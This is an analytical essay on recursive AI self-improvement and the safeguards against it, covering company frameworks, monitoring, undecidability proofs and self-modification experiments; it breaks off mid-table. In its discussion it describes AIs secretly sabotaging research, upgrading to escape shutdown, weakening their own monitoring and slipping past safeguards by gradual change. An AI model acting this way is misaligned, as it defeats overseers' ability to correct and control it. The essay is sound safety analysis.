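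To support the first claim, Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more capable successor. If it trains the successor to value only the clips that the successor itself makes, it has created a competitor for metal. Rewarding both systems for the same total number of clips would remove that conflict but might still fail because of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that coincided with the rewarded one during training. In an experiment Salib describes, researchers trained a system to open chests with keys in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

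In the same way, the paper-clip AI might have learned to value bending metal, while its successor finds that casting is faster and learns to value that instead. The successor would please the factory's owner but be a failure by the first AI's values. To pass on its actual goal, the first AI would have to find that goal in its own weights, and human researchers cannot yet do this reliably either.

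Salib's second claim depends on the order in which a system gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. He assesses the danger to people in each of the six possible orders.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the system does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves itself at first, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
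| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it has the other two abilities | Low |
| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks AI systems will most likely learn to recognise the risk of self-improvement first, then to improve themselves, and only then to align a successor, because easier abilities tend to arrive earlier. To recognise the risk, a system must understand that it has goals and that a stronger system could have different ones. To improve itself, it must also be able to do advanced AI research. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be far more ways to build a capable system than a capable and aligned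 one. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, but only a few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment.

Salib also argues that the more dangerous orders would have an upside. If alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems can influence it, because they will wait until they can align their successors.

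Even if each system preferred to wait, competition might push them all to improve themselves, just as it may be pushing people to improve AI. Salib's third claim is that AI systems could avoid this more easily than people could, because they might be able to read one another's code or predict exact copies of themselves, and because there would be few of them at first. They might also obstruct human researchers by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. That would slow self-improvement, but it would be a serious failure of alignment.

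Salib's evidence for the second claim also shows a weakness in it. He supports the order he proposes by noting that GPT-4 could readily explain the risk, including the risk that one AI poses to another. By 2026, much more capable models were doing a large share of the work on their successors at Anthropic and OpenAI. The ability to explain a danger is evidently not enough to make a model avoid it, though this does not refute Salib's prediction, which is about systems that have a say in whether to improve themselves.

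### Ways around the reluctance

A system might choose upgrades that are unlikely to affect its goals, such as faster chips, more memory, a search tool or programs that each do one job. It could also run temporary copies of itself and delete them after each task. Salib replies that copies may compete if each values only its own results. He accepts that better hardware is fairly low-risk, but says a system might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people could notice. A large increase in speed alone could also change a system's priorities.

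These replies are strong when the change is sudden and radical, but weaker when it is gradual. A system could make a small change, test whether its behaviour still served the old goal, and use its new ability to check the next change more thoroughly. It could also keep a backup, but this helps only if something other than the changed system decides whether to restore it, because a system with a new goal would have no reason to go back.

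If a system did learn to align its successors with itself, it would lose its reason to wait before improving itself. People would be no safer, because the successors would share the system's goals, whatever those were. A simple goal may also be easier to pass on than a complicated set of human values. If so, the systems least aligned with human values might start improving themselves while better-aligned ones were still waiting.

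Some systems may never recognize the risk. One could try changes at random and keep those that raise its score, as evolution does, without any idea that it has goals it could lose. Salib thinks this would work less reliably than deliberate research. He acknowledges that people might build narrow systems of this kind to improve AI, and he calls this a serious danger. But he excludes them from his argument because they would not be improving themselves to achieve their own goals.

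### When a risky upgrade is worth it

An agent that recognises a risk must still decide whether to take it. Suppose an agent cares only about how many paper clips exist and expects to make 100 million with its present abilities. An upgraded successor would make 150 million if it kept this goal and none if it dropped it. Let *p* be the probability that the successor drops the goal.

If the agent upgrades, it can expect 150 × (1 − *p*) million clips. This equals 100 million when *p* is one-third, so an agent that maximises the expected number of clips should upgrade if *p* is lower than that and stay as it is if *p* is higher.

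In general, an upgrade that multiplies output by *g* is worthwhile when *p* is less than 1 − 1/*g*. That limit is about 9 percent for a 10 percent gain, 50 percent if output doubles, and 90 percent if output increases tenfold. A system that expected a huge gain could therefore understand Salib's argument and still upgrade itself.

Suppose an agent repeats the upgrade ten times, and each round raises output by 50 percent but carries a 10 percent chance of losing the goal. Expected output would be about 20 times the original, but the chance that the goal survived would be only about 35 percent. An agent that maximised expected output would therefore continue upgrading even though it would probably lose its goal.

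Other assumptions change the limit:

- **A modest goal.** An agent that wants exactly 1,000 clips and is already 95 percent sure of making them can gain at most 5 percentage points. It should not accept more than a 5 percent risk of losing the goal.
- **A hostile successor.** In the original example, suppose that a successor without the goal would also melt down 50 million existing clips. The limit then falls from one-third to one-quarter.
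- **A threat of shutdown.** Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that people will shut the agent down before it makes any clips, and that upgrading would remove this threat. Staying as it is would then be worth only 40 million clips, and the limit would rise to about 73 percent.

The threat of shutdown is realistic, because AI companies regularly replace their models. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones, and treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research. It could equally be a reason for AIs to gamble on improving themselves. These calculations assume that an AI can estimate the risk and consistently maximises expected value, which may not be true of current models.

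### Improvement to order

People ordered the self-improvement at AI companies in 2026, as they had ordered the work of AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, so it did not depend on any system wanting to improve.

A system that follows such an order does not need a long-term goal that greater ability would serve, so Gallow's result does not count against this route to self-improvement. It also does not need to consider whether its successor will share its goals, the step Salib's argument depends on. The first premise can therefore be true even if no model wants anything, as long as companies keep ordering the work, which competition encourages them to do.

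If a model were reluctant to improve itself, its developers could retrain it or give the work to another model. Its reluctance would stop the process only if it could resist them, for instance by secretly sabotaging the research. Such a model would not be corrigible, since it would be working against its developers' decisions. A fully obedient model would be safer in that respect, but its caution could not protect people if its developers underestimated the danger.

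Which safeguards can work also depends on whether the system wants to improve itself or a company orders it to. If a company orders the work, it uses the company's computers and budget, so the company can end it by cancelling the project, and a government can require the company to do so. A system that wanted to improve itself might continue after the project was cancelled and would have a reason to hide what it was doing.

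An AI system that is ordered to improve itself could also start trying to do so without orders. Developers train agents on long research tasks by rewarding success, and an agent that obtains more computing power or better tools will often succeed more. Through goal misgeneralisation, it might come to pursue these things for their own sake, much as the system in the chest experiment kept collecting keys it could not use. The agent could then keep trying to improve itself even after the company cancelled the project.

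## What safeguards exist and what sets each one off

What sets a safeguard off matters as much as its timing and coverage, which are the subject of premise 2. A locked door works whether or not anyone expects a burglar, but an alarm needs a sensor that can recognise a break-in, and a police patrol needs somebody to call it. Safeguards for AI differ in the same way, and premise 3 is a problem for the ones that depend on somebody noticing.

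### Training the model to refuse or stop

Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests and to accept limits on what it does. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

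If such training works, it applies wherever the model is used, so it could cover every route on which the model itself does the work, even when nobody is watching. But the developers have to foresee the kind of situation in which the model should hold back, and the model has to recognise that situation when it arises. This is harder for self-improvement than for a request to design a weapon, because most work on a successor is ordinary programming. For example, a request to speed up a training script looks much like a request to speed up any other script.

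The larger gap is that a duty to obey people does not stop a model from improving its successor when people tell it to. Training models to refuse AI research would close this gap, but Anthropic and OpenAI use their models for that research. A model's willingness to accept shutdown has no effect until someone orders a shutdown, and that person needs a reason to order it.

### Isolation, computing limits and restricted access

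Other safeguards limit what a model can reach. The most basic is a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment where code can run without touching anything outside. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the stricter isolation the company introduced after the July incident in its research infrastructure. Model-written code must now run in stronger sandboxes, and OpenAI has cut more of its risky workloads off from the internet. It designed these controls so that one compromised workload does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

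Isolation is always on, so it does not depend on anyone knowing that a model is dangerous. It guards against improvement that needs outside resources, such as extra computers or a place to run a copy, but not against improvement that uses what the company has put inside the isolated environment. An agent assigned to AI research needs training code, data and chips in there with it. The agent's results also have to leave that environment to be of any use.

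A limit on computing power is triggered by measured use alone. Training a large model takes so much computing power that a cap can hold back any route to self-improvement that ends in a large training run, whether a person or an AI agent started it. Rewriting the scaffold around a model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, takes far less. A cap also measures only chips and hours, and how much ability a model gains from them depends on the training method. To enforce a cap, a company must be able to see what is running. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

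Developers can also restrict access to the weights and the training code. In its record of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) lists security controls first set out in 2024. More than one person has to authorise access to the weights, the access is temporary, and researchers get tools that let them work without handling the weights directly. These controls cover theft and tampering by people or AI systems. They do not restrain an agent that has permission to work on the next model, so they depend on someone deciding sensibly beforehand which permissions an agent needs.

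### Human approval and monitoring

Unlike most safeguards, an approval requirement blocks work until a person agrees, so nobody needs to detect a danger first. It covers every route to self-improvement that needs the approver's agreement, provided the approver understands the change.

OpenAI has proposed a stricter safeguard for large training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally the document would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. The team that wants to continue would bear the burden of proof. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous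 for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal would not cover a better scaffold, because it applies only to training runs.

Monitoring allows work to continue while checking for signs of trouble. In the system OpenAI described in August, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.

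If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a sensible way to handle ignorance, because nobody has to prove that the danger is real before the activity is paused. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. At first the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools and a model at least as capable as one called Sol. On August 7 it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

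The pause rule helps only after an alert, and the investigators' list contains only misconduct. An agent that has permission to work on training code and makes training twice as efficient does nothing on that list. Monitoring is therefore much better at detecting a system that tries to improve itself against its developers' wishes than one that improves its successor at their request. Monitoring also has to stay on, and OpenAI has disclosed that its agents have at times weakened their own monitoring.

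OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. The safeguards could then improve along with the abilities they guard against, but they would also depend on AI systems behaving well.

### Company thresholds for automated research

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer, at which stronger safeguards are required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* all contain thresholds for AI that does AI research.

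| Framework | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles (or Anthropic expects it to), plausibly because of automated research | Ambitious security research, complete logs of critical AI development, alignment assessments, tougher tests of safeguards, and risk reports with outside review |
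| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), "High" | A model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024 | Stronger security, and no deployment until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks |
| OpenAI, version 2, "Critical" | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a whole generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Safeguards during development too, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified the standard they must meet |
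| Google DeepMind, version 3, acceleration | Use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | High security for the weights, and a safety case before release |
| Google DeepMind, version 3, automation | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with a still higher level of security |

In Anthropic's second trigger, "double the rate" means as much progress in one year as two years would normally bring. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Gains multiply from year to year, so a year at double the rate would bring a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9) rather than 18 (9 × 2).

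The doubling has to hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose that progress without AI would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year, because the easy ideas had run out, and that AI brings it back up to 9. AI has then doubled the rate compared with the first baseline, since one year now brings two years' worth of progress (3 × 3 = 9), but progress is no faster than before, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic chose this result deliberately in July 2026, reasoning that such a trend might just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. The choice is defensible for a measure of speed, but AI could take over most of the research without setting off this trigger if the pace stayed normal, and detecting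 that would then depend on the trigger about replacing staff.

The words "observe or expect" make the trigger more useful. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that by the time test results show a faster trend, the research behind the tested models is already over. Anthropic relied on the word "expect" in November 2026, when it declared the threshold met based on its expectations for future models.

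None of the steps that follow stops the research. The "eyes on everything" plan, for example, is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from the published principles for Claude. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. A developer would have to argue convincingly that even its chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models were unlikely to cause one themselves. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Earlier versions of the policy set required protections for each level of ability and promised a pause if those protections were missing, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

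OpenAI's Critical level goes further, since it can halt development. *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. For self-improvement, the trigger based on speed would come late. It requires each generation to take one-fifth as long as in 2024, or about four weeks, for "several months." If that means three months, about three generations would pass before the trigger was met.

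The other Critical trigger, a superhuman research-scientist agent, could take effect sooner, but only if someone recognises such an agent. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the framework gives no criterion for distinguishing one from existing models, which already surpass people at some narrow research tasks. It also criticises OpenAI for never defining the protections a Critical model would need. The omission does less harm because development has to stop until the definition exists, but OpenAI writes the definition itself and could do so whenever it wanted to continue.

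Google DeepMind's acceleration level depends on the effects that use of a model has already had. To compensate, Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026, it also added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains to help spot risks earlier. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the addition but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

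The same is largely true of all three. A threshold can cover every route to improvement because it is defined by the result, not the method, but it takes effect only after the company decides that the result has occurred. Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic requires an outside review if a model crosses the research threshold and the published risk report omits information that a safety researcher would need. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 safety document without an outside evaluator. Kumari reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that voluntary frameworks might have to become widely mandated standards, perhaps with third-party auditors.

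OpenAI is revising its framework, and on November 30 it proposed a different trigger for the whole industry, described in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and raise those limits as safeguards improved. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests comparing models using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so a lower score means better predictions.

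Perplexity has an advantage over the existing triggers because nobody has to decide why a model improved or whether it resembles a research scientist. Developers also calculate perplexity during pre-training anyway. But it measures only the underlying model, so it would not change if an agent improved itself by rewriting its scaffold.

### Models used only inside a company

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first, and some never to be released. One reason is that AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company may gain more by using a model for research than by selling access to it.

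Many safeguards are tied to release. OpenAI's High level holds back deployment, and Google DeepMind's safety case needs the approval of a corporate governance body before a model becomes generally available, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. This timing makes sense for risks such as help with biological weapons, where the danger rises sharply once millions of people can use the model. But a model can do all its work on its successor before any customer sees it, and the company can then release the successor instead. Even thorough checks on the successor would come after the earlier model had finished that work.

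The companies have started to close this gap. Google DeepMind extended its approach in 2025 to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and release. Sandboxes are the main protection during research, while internal deployment relies on alignment tests and close monitoring. Safeguards on a model that works on its successor therefore depend heavily on monitoring for misconduct.

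Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has already analysed publicly. Its regular risk reports must also cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Both requirements apply even to models that are never released, but at the pace described in OpenAI's Critical definition, the next generation of models could be finished before the analysis of the last one is published.

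Stix and colleagues recommend several layers of protection because they assume each will have gaps. Before using a model internally, companies would test it for *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They would also decide which staff and AI systems may use the model, and for what. One new body would oversee decisions about internal deployment, and another would do the monitoring. Before internal use began, companies would describe the model's abilities and safeguards to selected staff and government agencies. They would also draw up emergency plans with governments.

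Existing law may already cover more than the release of AI systems. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that "deploy" could usually be read more broadly than public or commercial release.

### Four minimum measures

In 2024, a group of international scientists proposed a red line under which no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) thought it was unclear what would count as meaningful approval. They held a two-day workshop with 20 participants from research, industry, civil society and government, which produced two thresholds and four measures.

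A company reaches the first threshold when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity in software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers would. Two measures should be ready by then.

**Understanding how models are made.** People at the company should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains its models, tests them and establishes that they are safe. This guards against sabotage, because an AI agent with its own goals might corrupt training data or falsify a safety experiment. People should not rely on AI to judge the safety evidence unless they have compelling grounds to trust it. This safeguard needs no trigger, and it covers every route to self-improvement that changes how a company makes its models. Its drawback is that research can go no faster than people can follow it.

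**Detecting misuse of computing power.** The company should be able to detect agents using large amounts of computing power for something nobody authorised, such as a training run of their own. Clymer and colleagues suggest monitoring, limits on experiments, and a response plan that can end in shutting the agents down. The tools must work even against agents that try to evade them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy. This measure covers only self-improvement that the company did not order.

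AI agents reach the second threshold when they can gain catastrophic abilities within about a year. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would need less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never reach this threshold. The other two measures should be ready in case it does.

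**Telling the government.** Developers should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research, including risks from internal models. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, government institutes tested models only before release, so rapid progress inside a company could catch a government unprepared. Disclosure depends on the developer knowing about the risk. Clymer and colleagues partly address this problem by suggesting that governments continuously test internal models and interview technical staff, which could reveal risks that the company's managers had missed.

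**Preventing theft.** Security should be good enough to stop well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves from taking critical software out of the company. A stolen model at this level could keep improving, so a leak would get worse with time. This measure stops self-improvement from spreading to places without safeguards, but does not slow it at the company where it began.

Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". The thresholds work as deadlines, which suits premise 2, because a company that prepares for a date does not have to recognise the moment when it arrives. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waited for clear signs would start too late.

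They also think that growing automation is unlikely to surprise developers, who can track how much code agents write, how long a task agents can manage and how helpful staff find them. This is a reasonable reply to premise 3 about automation, but a weaker one about danger, because none of these indicators shows what a successor will be able to do or whether it will behave as intended. The first threshold is also hard to measure directly, because no company will lay off half its researchers to make the comparison.

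### A cheaper training method

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a training run loads its data slowly. While running small tests, which it is allowed to do, the agent notices that reordering the data lets a model reach the same score with half the computing power. It reports this along with the answer to the original question. The company adopts the method and keeps its budget the same, so the next model gets the equivalent of twice as much training and is more capable. This is self-improvement by the definition used here, though nobody intended it.

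Training the model to refuse would not help, because the task was ordinary and the agent broke no rule. The agent would not trigger the sandbox either, since it stayed inside and described the discovery in a report that the engineer had asked for. Restrictions on the weights would not cover a finding about the order of the data.

A limit on computing power would keep the agent's tests small, but that would not have hindered it in this case. The limit would then apply to the next training run but allow twice as much progress as before. Legal rules based on computing power have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under European law, relies on computing thresholds, but its *Preparedness Framework* does not.

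OpenAI's monitoring would find no unauthorised access, theft, destruction or attempt to defeat a safeguard. Anthropic's logs would record the discovery, and investigators could later trace the successor's abilities back to it, but lower cost is not among the problems the company plans to search for.

The change would trigger human review, because someone has to approve it before the company uses it. The reviewer would probably ask whether the method works and how much it saves, and the answers would favor approval. If the company followed the first of the four minimum measures, its staff would also have to understand why the new data order works and whether it affects what the model learns to value. This would be the most useful response, provided that staff saw data order as a safety matter. A duty to document safety before each large reinforcement learning run would give them a second chance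 to ask about its effect on the model's values.

One discovery would almost certainly not trigger the capability thresholds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, and the threshold is an 81-fold gain. A discovery that halved the computing needed would raise the year's gain to 18-fold. Three such discoveries would raise it to 72-fold, so it would take a fourth to reach the threshold. Even then, the company would have to consider their combined effect and conclude that automation was plausibly responsible. OpenAI's Critical level requires a much larger acceleration, sustained for months.

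The next model might trigger a limit on perplexity while still in training, even if nobody knew about the agent's discovery, because the extra effective training would make it better at predicting text. But if it did not trigger the limit, the method would remain available for the model after it.

If the agent had instead started a large training run of its own to test the idea, the computing limit could have blocked the run, monitoring should have raised an alert, and the teams would have had to pause the work unless they could show that the alert was false. Existing safeguards handle an agent that exceeds its orders much better than one that carries them out unusually well.

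A company could cover the second case by keeping a running total of how much its training methods have improved since the last safety review, and holding a new review when the total passes a set amount. The figures would be easy to collect, because the tests used to decide whether to adopt a new method also measure how much it saves. The total would have to include small savings, and the company would still need people able to judge what the next model might do with the combined savings.

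## What can be guaranteed about a system that changes itself

Ideally, a company that reviews changes to its models would have a proof that each changed system will behave as intended. Nobody at the company would then need to recognise the danger. Mathematicians have shown that no method can supply such a proof in every case. Since 2025, researchers have also measured how repeated changes made without such proofs affect the safety of AI systems.

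### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever, and it is often hard to tell which. For example, a program could check the even numbers above 2 in order and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It finishes only if such a number exists, which mathematicians have been trying to determine since the eighteenth century.

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish. If a checker could always answer this correctly, someone could use it to build a contrary program. The contrary program would take the text of any program and use the checker to find out whether that program would finish when given its own text as input. It would then run forever if the checker answered yes, and stop if the checker answered no. When given its own text, the contrary program would do the opposite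 of what the checker predicted, so no such checker can exist. Computer scientists call a question like this *undecidable*.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used this result to show that harm is undecidable too. They assumed the best case, that people can write an exact definition of harm in a programming language. Their proof has four steps.

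1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can affect nothing outside, and then does something that certainly harms people.
3. The new program reaches the harmful act only if T finishes, so it does harm exactly when T finishes.
4. A procedure that could decide whether any program does harm could therefore decide whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

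Alfonseca and colleagues applied this to a superintelligent machine by assuming that it could run any program and that at least one of its possible operations harms people. They concluded that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

The title of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper is stronger than its theorem. They call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They proved that no strategy can do this correctly for every program. The theorem doesn't rule out strategies that err only by stopping harmless programs, such as never running any program at all.

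### Predicting a more capable successor

Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to many other questions. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has a particular property, if that property meets two conditions, which Fox (2024) sets out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. The first is that some programs have the property and others don't. The second is that the property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how the program works.

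"Will produce a more capable successor" meets both conditions if "more capable" means, for example, scoring higher than a particular existing model on a fixed, timed test. The four-step proof also works with a small change. The new program runs T on I, discards the result, and then outputs a model that beats the existing one. It produces a more capable successor if and only if T finishes, so no general procedure can predict which programs will produce one.

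Fox thinks Alfonseca and colleagues took Rice's theorem too far when they applied it to intelligence. He argues that a chatbot that needed a year for each reply would hardly count as intelligent, even if its replies were identical to those of a fast one. If speed matters, intelligence depends partly on how a program works, and Rice's theorem does not apply. Fox makes a similar point about containment. A program might write a secret into its memory and erase it before producing any output, but someone watching the memory could still read it. If containment is defined to forbid such leaks, Fox considers it an open question whether containment is decidable, though he suspects it is not.

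This objection does not affect the result about successors, because the successor, including its speed, is the first program's output. Fox also accepts that containment is undecidable under the definition Alfonseca and colleagues used.

### What a cautious guard can do

These theorems are about procedures that must work for every program, whereas a developer usually needs to assess one particular program. Fox stresses that Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from settling a particular case. Alfonseca and colleagues likewise note that engineers can prove certain restricted kinds of program correct, and have done so for train scheduling. They doubt that this will help with superintelligence, which would run on general-purpose code and take the state of the world as its input. Their doubt is reasonable for a whole AI system but weaker for a small part of one, such as the code that enforces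 a limit on computing power.

People can always find out whether a program will do something within a set number of steps, such as a billion, by running it for that many steps in isolation. But the test takes as much computing as the real run and needs the same inputs. Nobody can supply those inputs in advance for an agent that will deal with people and the internet.

Developers could also build a guard that spends up to an hour looking for a proof that a proposed change is harmless and rejects the change if it finds none. If its definition of harm is right, it never approves a harmful change. The theorem implies that it must reject some harmless ones, because otherwise it would perfectly sort all programs into harmful and harmless. The Linux operating system uses such a guard for small programs that users load into its core. The guard admits a program only after establishing that the program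 will finish and stay within its permitted memory, and programmers sometimes have to rewrite harmless code to get it accepted.

How practical it is to allow only self-improvements that are proven harmless depends on the kind of change. A proof is feasible for a short piece of scaffold code that sets how many times an agent may retry a task. For a change to billions of weights, nobody can yet define "harmless" in terms of the weights, so the guard would reject nearly everything. A company that used it would give up most of its progress and fall behind less careful competitors. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed an exact definition of harm as their best case, but that definition is what developers lack most. Without it, developers could not specify what a procedure should check, even if harm were decidable.

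### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the *Gödel machine*, a system that must prove a change to its own code is worthwhile before making it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the early theoretical studies of self-improvement. One part of the machine acts in the world and collects rewards. Another part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code, environment and utility function. The machine switches to new code when it finds a proof that switching now would bring more expected utility than continuing to search. The new code may replace any part of the old, including the part that searches for proofs.

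Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. A rewrite would take 100 steps, during which the machine would earn nothing, and would raise the reward to 1.2 units per step afterwards. Rewriting would earn 900 × 1.2 = 1,080 units, compared with 1,000 for keeping the old code, so the machine would rewrite. With only 500 steps left, rewriting would earn 400 × 1.2 = 480 units, compared with 500 for keeping the old code, so the machine would not rewrite. A full proof would also have to consider whether the machine might find a better rewrite if it waited. Because the comparison includes waiting, Schmidhuber could prove that every rewrite the machine makes is the best choice available, given its axioms.

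The machine evaluates each rewrite by its present utility function, so it would reject one that made later versions pursue something else, unless that served its present goal. Omohundro and Salib thought a self-improving system would want this assurance before changing itself.

A Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement, but the proof gives people limited assurance. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a disastrous rewrite is good. If the utility function omits something people care about, every later version will omit it too. The machine also misses some real improvements because, as Kurt Gödel showed, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Nobody has axioms that could be used to prove anything useful about how a modern neural network will behave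 in the world. The Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, tests its changes instead of proving that they are improvements.

### Why a system cannot vouch for its equal

Another difficulty with proof arises when a system builds a successor that will also make decisions by proof. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, point to research on how an agent could justify trusting a successor it cannot fully simulate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this in 2013 using "tiling" agents, each of which builds another on the same pattern. They named the difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*, after the logician Martin Löb.

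Suppose an agent acts only after proving that the action is safe, using a set of axioms and rules called T. It could build a faster successor that does the same. Checking each of the successor's actions would waste the extra speed, so the agent needs one general proof that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Since the successor also uses T, the agent has to prove, using T, that whatever T proves is true.

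The false statement 0 = 1 shows why this fails. The agent would have to prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T already proves that 0 does not equal 1, this would also prove that T never proves 0 = 1, and so that T is free of contradictions. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Löb extended the result to every statement P by showing that such a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. The agent can therefore prove that an action is safe if the successor proves it safe only when the agent can already prove the same thing about that action. It would have to do this separately for each action, so it cannot obtain the general proof it needs.

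The agent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. For example, someone could start with T, add an axiom that T is reliable, add another that the enlarged system is reliable, and continue until T has 50 added axioms. An agent with the full set could approve a successor that lacks the last axiom, which could approve one that lacks the last two. The 50th successor would have none of the added axioms. Each successor might be faster than the one before, but it would be able to prove less.

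A Gödel machine faces the same problem when a rewrite lets the new version rewrite itself again, because the proof that the first rewrite is beneficial must also cover the later ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial workarounds, and later researchers studied agents that reason with probabilities and so do not need certainty.

The obstacle shows that an agent held to this standard of proof could not approve an endless series of successors equal to itself. It does not show that those successors would be dangerous. This limit would help anyone who wanted to prevent recursive self-improvement, but a developer who wanted the series to continue would have to accept weaker evidence, which in practice means testing.

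### What happened to safety in experiments

Several studies have tested AI systems before and after they changed themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined changes to a model's weights, memory, tools and *workflow* (the sequence of steps that one or more agents follow). *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) focused on the weights. The table shows the share of harmful requests the systems refused.

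| Study | What changed | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Memory, after three rounds of coding tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% |
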